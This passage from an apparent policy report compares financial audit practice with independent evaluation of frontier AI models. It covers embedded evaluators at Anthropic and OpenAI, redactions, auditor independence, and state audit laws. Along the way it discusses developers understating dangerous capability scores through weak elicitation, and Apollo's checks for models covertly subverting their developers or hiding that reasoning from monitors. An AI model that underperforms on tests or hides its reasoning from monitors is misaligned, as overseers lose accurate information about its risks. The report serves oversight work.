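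Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies taking part in the fraud. The verdict in his trial will probably not come until 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Terminprobleme* (2026).

### Confirming a capability test from outside

Like the trustee's letters, a developer's transcripts and written answers may be accurate, but they come from the company under audit or from someone it chose. For the hypothetical test of 200 network intrusions, an auditor could look for records held by other people.

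| Outside source | What it could confirm | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company that rents computers to the developer | How much computing the developer used, and when | Whether the harness and prompts were any good |
| Specialists who wrote the exercises or attacked the model | What they delivered and reported, including findings the developer left out | Abilities they did not look for |
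| Customers and evaluators with early access | The best score they reached, and how | Abilities that nobody tried to draw out |

The auditor should use contracts and payment records to decide whom to ask, because a developer could leave a dissatisfied tester off its own list. The developer would also have to release the people the auditor asks from confidentiality agreements. They may still not be fully independent, because some large cloud companies have invested in the AI developers they serve, and an evaluator may want early access to the next model.

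These sources could show that the 200 runs took place, or that the developer left out a better result. They can't confirm a low capability the way a bank confirms a balance, because another tester who failed may also have used weak methods.

The auditor could also ask for a demonstration, as EY did with the €440 million. Without notice, the auditor could bring ten new exercises that an older, weaker model can solve and watch the developer's staff run them on the new model. If the new model fails most of them, something is probably wrong with the harness or the version under test. This test would take little effort and would help catch broken tools and invented results, but it wouldn't show how well the model could do on harder exercises.

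An audit team discussing fraud would have to consider how easily a developer could understate a score. Wirecard's managers needed false documents and outside help, but a developer only needs to settle for a mediocre harness or stop improving the prompts early, and its staff may not think of this as dishonest. Evaluation auditors could therefore presume that every low score on a dangerous capability is at risk of understatement until they have evidence against it, just as financial auditors presume a risk of fraud in revenue.

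### The experiment in Gujarat

EY earned nearly €10 million from its Wirecard audits over the decade. One case can't show whether the fee affected its judgement, but an experiment can give better evidence of whether fees influence auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system.

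The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 joined the new system and the rest kept the old one, according to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
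- An independent agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a false report.

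The researchers chose the plants at random, so the new system very likely caused the improvement. But they applied it as a package, so we can't tell from the results how much each part contributed. The back-checks might have caused most of the improvement, in which case auditors might have become honest even if the plants had kept paying them. To test every combination of random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks, the researchers would have had to split the plants into eight groups of about 59, and might have struggled to detect differences between groups that small.

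### Inspecting the auditors

In financial auditing, the PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year and publishes the share with serious deficiencies. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
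| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For all the firms it inspected, including small ones, the PCAOB gave a rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence when it signed its opinion, but not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its books. The inspectors found deficiencies in eight of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed, and put none of the eight in the category for incorrect opinions.

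The rates don't describe a typical audit either, because inspectors choose most audits that look risky. All eight deficient KPMG audits were among the 48 chosen this way. Inspectors found no deficiencies in the 12 they picked at random, but with a sample that small, the true deficiency rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence).

The sharp fall in 2025 may also reflect more lenient inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds of such a large improvement happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. It notes that the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members, and suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, though it says this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The calculation also can't rule out a change in which audits the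 inspectors chose, and the PCAOB itself warns against comparing years.

NTIA lists a similar oversight board for AI among the ideas it received, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Inspectors who read an evaluation auditor's files could find that the auditor accepted a 6% score after only an interview and a look at the test plan. They would be less likely to find under-elicitation that the auditor had also missed. To catch it, the body would need something closer to Gujarat's back-checks, with a second team trying its own methods on the same model.

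### Whether a pool would improve elicitation

The main problem with the Gujarat auditors was dishonesty. They could measure what came out of a chimney, and a back-checker could soon measure it again. An auditor of AI evaluations needs better methods than the developer's, as well as honesty. Paying that auditor from a pool removes a reason to please the developer, but it doesn't give the auditor a better evaluation harness.

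A flat fee could even discourage effort. Suppose a pool pays an auditor $300,000, and each extra week of elicitation costs the auditor $50,000. An auditor who stops a week early keeps the money. Now suppose that a second team rechecks one audit in four, and that the auditor pays a penalty P if the second team gets a much higher score. If an extra week of work lowers the chance of being beaten from 40% to 20%, the week is worth its cost to the auditor only when

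0.25 × (0.40 − 0.20) × P > $50,000

The penalty would have to exceed $1 million, over three times the fee, and few small evaluation firms could afford that. If the second team rechecked every audit, a penalty above $250,000 would be enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a pool would have to recheck often or pay for the extra weeks directly.

The pool could instead pay the auditor a bonus for beating the developer's score. That would reward effort, but also inflated scores, for example from training the model on the answers. The auditor would therefore have to repeat the gain on new exercises before collecting the bonus.

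A pool could also improve elicitation by building a strong harness once and sharing it among auditors, or by buying more computing than a developer would want to fund. But it couldn't make a developer hand over a version of the model without safeguards, or stop a developer from demanding the right to approve the report as a condition of access. OpenAI had that right over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

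### Pooled funding compared with payment by developers

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) make the most specific of these proposals for a pool in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Even $10 million would cover at least 16 level 1 audits at Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices. However, a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending, so it could pay much less than a rival with equally dangerous models.

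Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, by their account, ignored signs of fraud to keep the client. They argue that small AI assessors are especially vulnerable to this pressure because one developer may provide much of their income.

There is still a reasonable case for letting developers pay their auditors, as Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluators. A developer can hire an auditor as soon as a model is ready, without waiting for a fund to approve the work. It may also share more with a firm it has chosen and can hold to a contract. A single fund that picks every assessor might keep choosing teams with similar methods, and a variety of methods helps with elicitation. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and NTIA considers the US system relatively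 effective, although government oversight is a large part of it. If the recent fall in deficiency rates is real, audit firms improved while their clients were still paying them.

Audits paid for by the developer need other safeguards, though. US law requires a listed company's audit committee, which is independent of management, to hire the auditor and set the fee. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait for a set period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

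Legal liability could help too, but only if the damages are large enough. The Irish Times reported that without criminal intent, EY's liability in a civil case over Wirecard would be capped at €4 million, less than half of what it had earned from the audits.

As a compromise, the developer could pay for its own audit while an outside body chose the auditor, set the fee and sent a second team to recheck some of the results. This would keep most of what worked in Gujarat without requiring companies to pay for one another's audits. There are too few leading developers for an experiment that assigns whole companies to different systems, but each runs many evaluations. An outside body could randomly assign some evaluations to auditors it had chosen and let the developer choose auditors for the rest, then have the same second team try to get higher scores on all the evaluations.

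## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors, but in the autumn of 2026 both agreed to let some of them work inside the company. These *embedded evaluators* use internal systems, talk to staff and may be able to watch people design a test, whereas a financial auditor does most of an audit after the year has ended. No audit standard covers such arrangements, so the companies negotiated terms with each assessor, and the terms differ widely.

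### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12 to let independent observers evaluate the company's most powerful models. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the partnership, evaluating Anthropic's models and trying to make them misbehave, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

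METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on October 15, goes much further. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic fears architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for its rivals, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

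CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object without revealing what was redacted. This arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

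On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, namely Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI offers model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and discussions with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

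| | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | More limited than METR's | Similar to internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Transluce: models and documents approved in advance. Goodfire: "deep access" to models and systems |
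| Duration | Investment planned over five years | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported | Not reported |
| Funding | Anthropic pays | METR pays | Not reported | METR pays | Not reported |
| Choice of interviewees | Not reported | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects them; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Transluce: OpenAI approves them in advance. Goodfire: not reported |
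| Redaction | Not reported | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publication | More limited rights than METR's | No approval needed | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Not reported | Goodfire will publish some findings |

In an earlier pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work on site under escort. CNA reported that they could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose OpenAI's redactions.

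### Little of the work concerns capability tests

Most of the new work at OpenAI concerns *alignment*, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, or the safeguards that should catch a model that doesn't. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
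3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo could confirm all four and still not know whether a better harness would raise the hypothetical developer's 6% score on network intrusion. METR's work at OpenAI includes elicitation experiments, but they are meant to bring out misbehaviour rather than skill.

Evaluators still mostly test capabilities on older and weaker terms. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access through Anthropic's API for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR wasn't paid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not aim to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness, which should reduce the risk of a low score from bad configuration, but OpenAI had to approve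 the text.

Anthropic's programme includes some work on dangerous capabilities. Faculty's work covers model evaluations, and SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. But SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's safety practices without approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

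If a company can block an unfavourable review, a favourable one provides less assurance. If a developer commissioned four reviews of its low scores and published only the two that supported them, readers would see two independent endorsements and no dissent. The developer could reduce this problem by announcing each review when it begins, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared.

### Independence under accounting rules

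The international ethics code for accountants requires an auditor to be independent and to look independent to a reasonable, informed outsider. It generally bars a close business relationship with an audit client unless the relationship is insignificant to both sides and any financial interest is immaterial. The rule also covers other firms in the auditor's network.

Accenture would find this standard very hard to meet. Anthropic (2025) announced that it was forming a joint business group with Accenture and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's success beyond the fees for Faculty's work. Faculty's testers may be scrupulous and skilled at eliciting a model's capabilities, but an accountant with a similar relationship to Anthropic could not give an audit opinion on it. Faculty's results would be more useful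 if an unconnected team replicated the most important ones.

Goodfire has a different problem, which accountants call a *self-review threat*. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire later judged the safety of those runs, it would partly be judging its own advice. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the IAASB would class it as consulting.

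METR comes closest to what an accountant would call independent. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, although companies give it access and tokens. METR's August *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so METR doesn't need a developer's fees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't settle whether personal ties affect its judgement. An accountant would want METR to disclose any such ties its six people at Anthropic have, and to replace anyone whose ties are close.

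### When missing evidence changes an audit opinion

Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, an auditor who is missing evidence first considers whether its absence could conceal a material error. If it could, the auditor considers whether the possible effects are *pervasive*, which usually means they extend beyond particular items in the accounts or could affect a substantial part of them.

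Suppose a retailer keeps 8% of its assets in a warehouse that the auditor cannot visit. If an error there could be material but would not affect the rest of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of errors in that stock. If most of the retailer's sales records are missing, the auditor gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, stating that it could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. The auditor gives an *adverse opinion* when it does have enough evidence, and that evidence shows that the accounts are wrong in a material and pervasive way.

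If management causes the gap in evidence by restricting the audit, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction, tell the board if it refuses, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If none of this works and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

### What an auditor would make of Apollo's terms

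OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, and these redactions would not normally be a scope limitation because Apollo would already have seen the evidence.

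A more serious problem is that OpenAI can refuse to show Apollo some material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to hide data merely because it could be unfavourable. An auditor would still have a scope limitation, since the audit opinion depends on what evidence is missing, whatever management's reason for withholding it.

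Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Some of this is reasonable, because one person's recollection is weak evidence and an auditor would also try to corroborate it. But an auditor wouldn't need the client's permission to use what an employee said, and OpenAI may control the records Apollo needs to corroborate it.

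If Apollo gave audit opinions on its four claims, it could apply ISA 705 roughly as follows. The events are invented.

| What happens | Suitable opinion |
|---|---|
| Apollo examines the training data, and OpenAI removes the details from the report | No modification for missing evidence, but Apollo tells readers what they can't check |
| OpenAI withholds the reward records for one of five stages of training | Qualified opinion on the first claim |
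| OpenAI withholds most records of internal use | Disclaimer on the third claim |
| An employee describes a possible attempt at subversion by one model; OpenAI won't attest to it and withholds that model's records | Qualified opinion on the third claim if the doubt affects only that model, otherwise a disclaimer |
| Apollo finds a clear attempt in the records itself | Adverse opinion on the third claim |

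Apollo would have to be careful with qualified opinions on the third claim. A single attempt at subversion would disprove a claim that models have *never* attempted it, and the missing records could contain the only attempt. Limiting the claim to the models and weeks that Apollo examined would be safer.

Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing. But ISA 705 requires an auditor to change the opinion as well as mention the problem. A report with "we found no subversion" on its first page and a description of three refusals on page 40 would mislead many readers.

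Attestation could also discourage employees from speaking. If Apollo has spoken to only a few authorised people about a training run, OpenAI could probably guess who made a statement when Apollo asks it to attest to it. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for the same information in records first and asking for attestation only if that fails.

### A report with most of its key evidence removed

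The OpenAI assessors have not yet reported, and Apollo's four months would run into March 2027 even if it started immediately. The closest example of a finished report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says this work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

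Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing a roadmap for faster development would increase the risks that worry METR.

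METR saw the evidence, so a financial auditor could accept these redactions without qualifying the opinion. But readers of a financial audit have two protections that METR's readers lack. Accounting standards limit how an auditor can interpret the evidence, and inspectors can later read the auditor's files. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it. Anthropic could let another organisation read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agrees with METR.

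The access still led to a useful disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish this conclusion even though Anthropic could redact non-public information.

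### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed a public letter on what embedded evaluation requires before most of these agreements existed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on September 18 and sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with it. No payment depends on what they find.
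- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak to the board without a filter and publish their methods, terms and findings. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators can count on continued funding.
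- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees and can speak to relevant staff one-on-one. Exceptions protect only customers and other third parties.

Evaluation organisations stand to benefit from conditions like these, but most of them resemble what financial auditors already expect. METR's agreement with Anthropic nearly meets the conditions on access and publication, although its ban on seeing model architecture goes beyond the exceptions the letter allows. Faculty fails the first condition because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Apollo's terms do not fully meet the fifth because OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can interview.

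Some signatories have since had to accept less than they called for in the letter. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity. According to Mother Jones, Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics compared the November terms with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss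 their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams, and that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote to its announcement.

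OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can use a set process to get statements about things they learn informally. It also said the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

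The last argument has some merit, because an auditor judges access by the claim being tested, and Apollo may not need access to every internal system to find out whether a monitor can detect a model's reasoning. The argument about standards is weaker, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already given METR broader access. The November terms are better than a few days of queries before a release, but they are not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and hopes that OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step toward the original pledge.

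### Seeing the choices that kept a score low

An auditor who arrives after a capability test can see what the developer did but may find no record of the options it rejected. In the hypothetical test of 200 network intrusions, suppose an engineer tries a harness that lets the model go back and start again after a mistake, and the model gets much closer to the customer database in three trial runs. The team drops the harness because it would double the cost and delay the release, and it never enters the trial runs in the official log. An auditor who arrived later would see 200 failures and a test plan that staff followed exactly.

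An embedded evaluator who heard about the trial could ask the team to finish it before release, or run the harness independently. Similarly, accountants attend stocktakes because they can't check later what was on the shelves that day. Being present therefore addresses part of the completeness problem.

Part of the benefit of embedding an evaluator comes from access to records and people rather than from being there while the work is done. An auditor who came later might also discover the abandoned harness if they could read the team's messages, see every version of its code and interview staff privately. An embedded evaluator without access to Slack might miss it, because engineers often make such decisions in a few short messages.

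The choice of interviewees matters too. Say 20 people worked on the test and two of them know about the better harness. If the evaluator interviews five people at random, the chance of missing both is

(15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.55

or 55%. With ten interviews, it falls to about 24%. These figures do not apply if the developer chooses the interviewees, since it could leave out both people, deliberately or because it considers their work unimportant.

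Embedded evaluators also need time to examine the material they can access. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Even with enough time, evaluators who watch the staff learn only about the methods that the staff considered.

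Working closely with the staff can threaten an evaluator's independence. If the evaluator suggests a new harness early in the project and the score rises from 6% to 15%, the test is better, but the evaluator helped design it and may be reluctant to report that 15% still understates the model's capability. Friendships with staff can have a similar effect. Accountants call this a *familiarity threat* and address it partly by rotating the senior people on an audit. A four-month stay like Apollo's also limits familiarity, but it leaves less time to learn how the company's systems work.

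Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the law gives them access to its records, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. METR keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects confidential information but does not stop the team's six members from growing close to Anthropic's staff.

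The developer could instead divide the work between two outside teams. The embedded team would record the methods that staff tried, rejected or ran out of time for. It could also suggest improvements freely, because it would not give the final opinion. A second team, which had no part in designing the test, would receive that record and a version of the model without safeguards, and try to get a higher score.

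## Audit duties in law and the missing criteria for adequate testing

An embedded evaluator may learn exactly how a team tested a model and still have no agreed way to decide whether the team tried hard enough. Auditors under several new American laws will have the same problem, because lawmakers have started to require audits before anyone has settled what counts as adequate testing.

### What makes criteria suitable

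ISAE 3000 allows an assurance engagement only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Under the IAASB's definitions, relevant criteria produce information that helps users make decisions, neutral criteria produce unbiased information, and understandable criteria produce information users can follow. The practitioner decides how much weight to give each quality in a particular engagement.

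Suppose the developer that reported a score of 6% on network intrusion says that its staff used "appropriate elicitation methods". Under the standard, this phrase cannot serve as a criterion because it describes expectations too vaguely. It also fails the test of reliability, because one assessor might accept a week of rewriting prompts while another might insist on training the model further.

The practitioner must check that the criteria are suitable before accepting the work, and decline it as an assurance engagement if unsuitable criteria cannot be corrected. If the practitioner discovers the problem after accepting, they must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or disclaim a conclusion. They cannot avoid these requirements by offering limited assurance, because a subject that cannot be measured consistently enough for reasonable assurance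 is also unsuitable for limited assurance.

Legislators can make the practitioner's position easier by setting criteria in law, because the IAASB presumes that such criteria are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. It presumes the same of relevant criteria from recognised experts who followed a transparent process. However, if the law requires an engagement that lacks suitable criteria, the practitioner may carry it out but may not claim to have followed the standard. A vague audit law could therefore produce reports that the public mistakes for what accountants call assurance.

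### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues (2024) adapt financial auditing to algorithms in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They all worked for BABL AI, Brown's audit firm, which had used the method since 2022. In their *criterion audit*, an independent external auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first breaks the requirements into conditions clear enough to pass or fail on the evidence, and the system complies only if it meets them all.

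The auditor first learns how the system works and what it is for. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms an initial opinion. Next, the auditor checks whether the documents are true, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes the result for each criterion and an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed. The auditor can also test the system directly, which costs more but makes rubber-stamping less likely.

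Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can be only as good as the law behind it. A broad law gives the auditor little to enforce, while a narrow one can turn the audit into a checklist. The method also needs regulators, trained auditors and agreed meanings for each type of opinion, most of which the AI field lacks. They warn of *opinion shopping*, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to pass it. An audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose clients.

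### New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under the final rule, which took effect in July 2023, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and a summary of the results must be public.

The city fixed the main measurement, called the *impact ratio*. For software that selects candidates, this is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software recommends 50 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The impact ratio for women is

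0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But if the employer goes on to hire ten of the men and nine of the women, the ratio based on hiring is 0.9. Lam and colleagues would have the company justify its choice of outcome and data, and the auditor judge its reasons. These choices resemble a developer's choice of harness, since two people who choose differently can follow the same formula correctly and get very different results.

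Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under the law. Eight concern the impact ratios, and the other six concern who in the company is responsible for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. The law requires only the statistical analysis, but they added the other six because they considered the numbers insufficient on their own. Another auditor could omit those six, charge less and still meet the law's requirements.

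The city also doesn't require a tool to pass the audit. An employer using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 complies as long as the audit is recent and the summary is public. Publishing the summary has some value because applicants and journalists can see the ratio, but the law doesn't require the employer to act on it.

Even publication has been rare. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

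The EU started better with its Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms. According to Brown, the European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Audit firms handled questions about procedure well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because few criteria existed and each firm had to write its own. Brown's firm had lobbied for ISAE 3000, so his account of the shortcomings is more convincing than his praise for the framework.

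### What Illinois will ask auditors to judge

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits of developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

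Each developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

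The act is fairly strong on independence and access. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

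The act provides much less guidance on the quality of the testing. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use the first phrase for the rules on how to conduct an audit. Those rules do not define profit, and they do not define adequate elicitation either. The legislature also did not specify whether auditors must provide limited or reasonable assurance. A developer that made a weak promise about elicitation and kept it would pass, as it would in a compliance review.

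Another part of the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the audit covers the requirements of the whole section, an auditor could argue that "our model cannot carry out intrusions" is misleading if the developer barely tried to raise the 6% score. The developer would reply that the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Someone would then have to decide how much elicitation is reasonable, which the act leaves open.

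The same uncertainty affects access, because the auditor is entitled to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. A developer could argue that checking compliance with a framework requires only documents, not a version of the model without safeguards. The auditor could rebut this convincingly only if the audit clearly covered whether the developer's claims about capabilities are true.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer the audit duty covers. Bad publicity may deter developers more, provided the redactions leave enough for the public to understand.

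### California's laws and the White House Accord

California has focused on who may audit AI systems. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

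An earlier version of SB 813 also allowed an audit to measure a system against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly. Such a standard could include rules on elicitation, but someone would have to write them. An early version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Registering auditors can keep out those with conflicts of interest, but a registered and honest auditor still needs criteria for judging the developer's work.

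The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. As the National Law Review describes it, each company commits to four layers of control:

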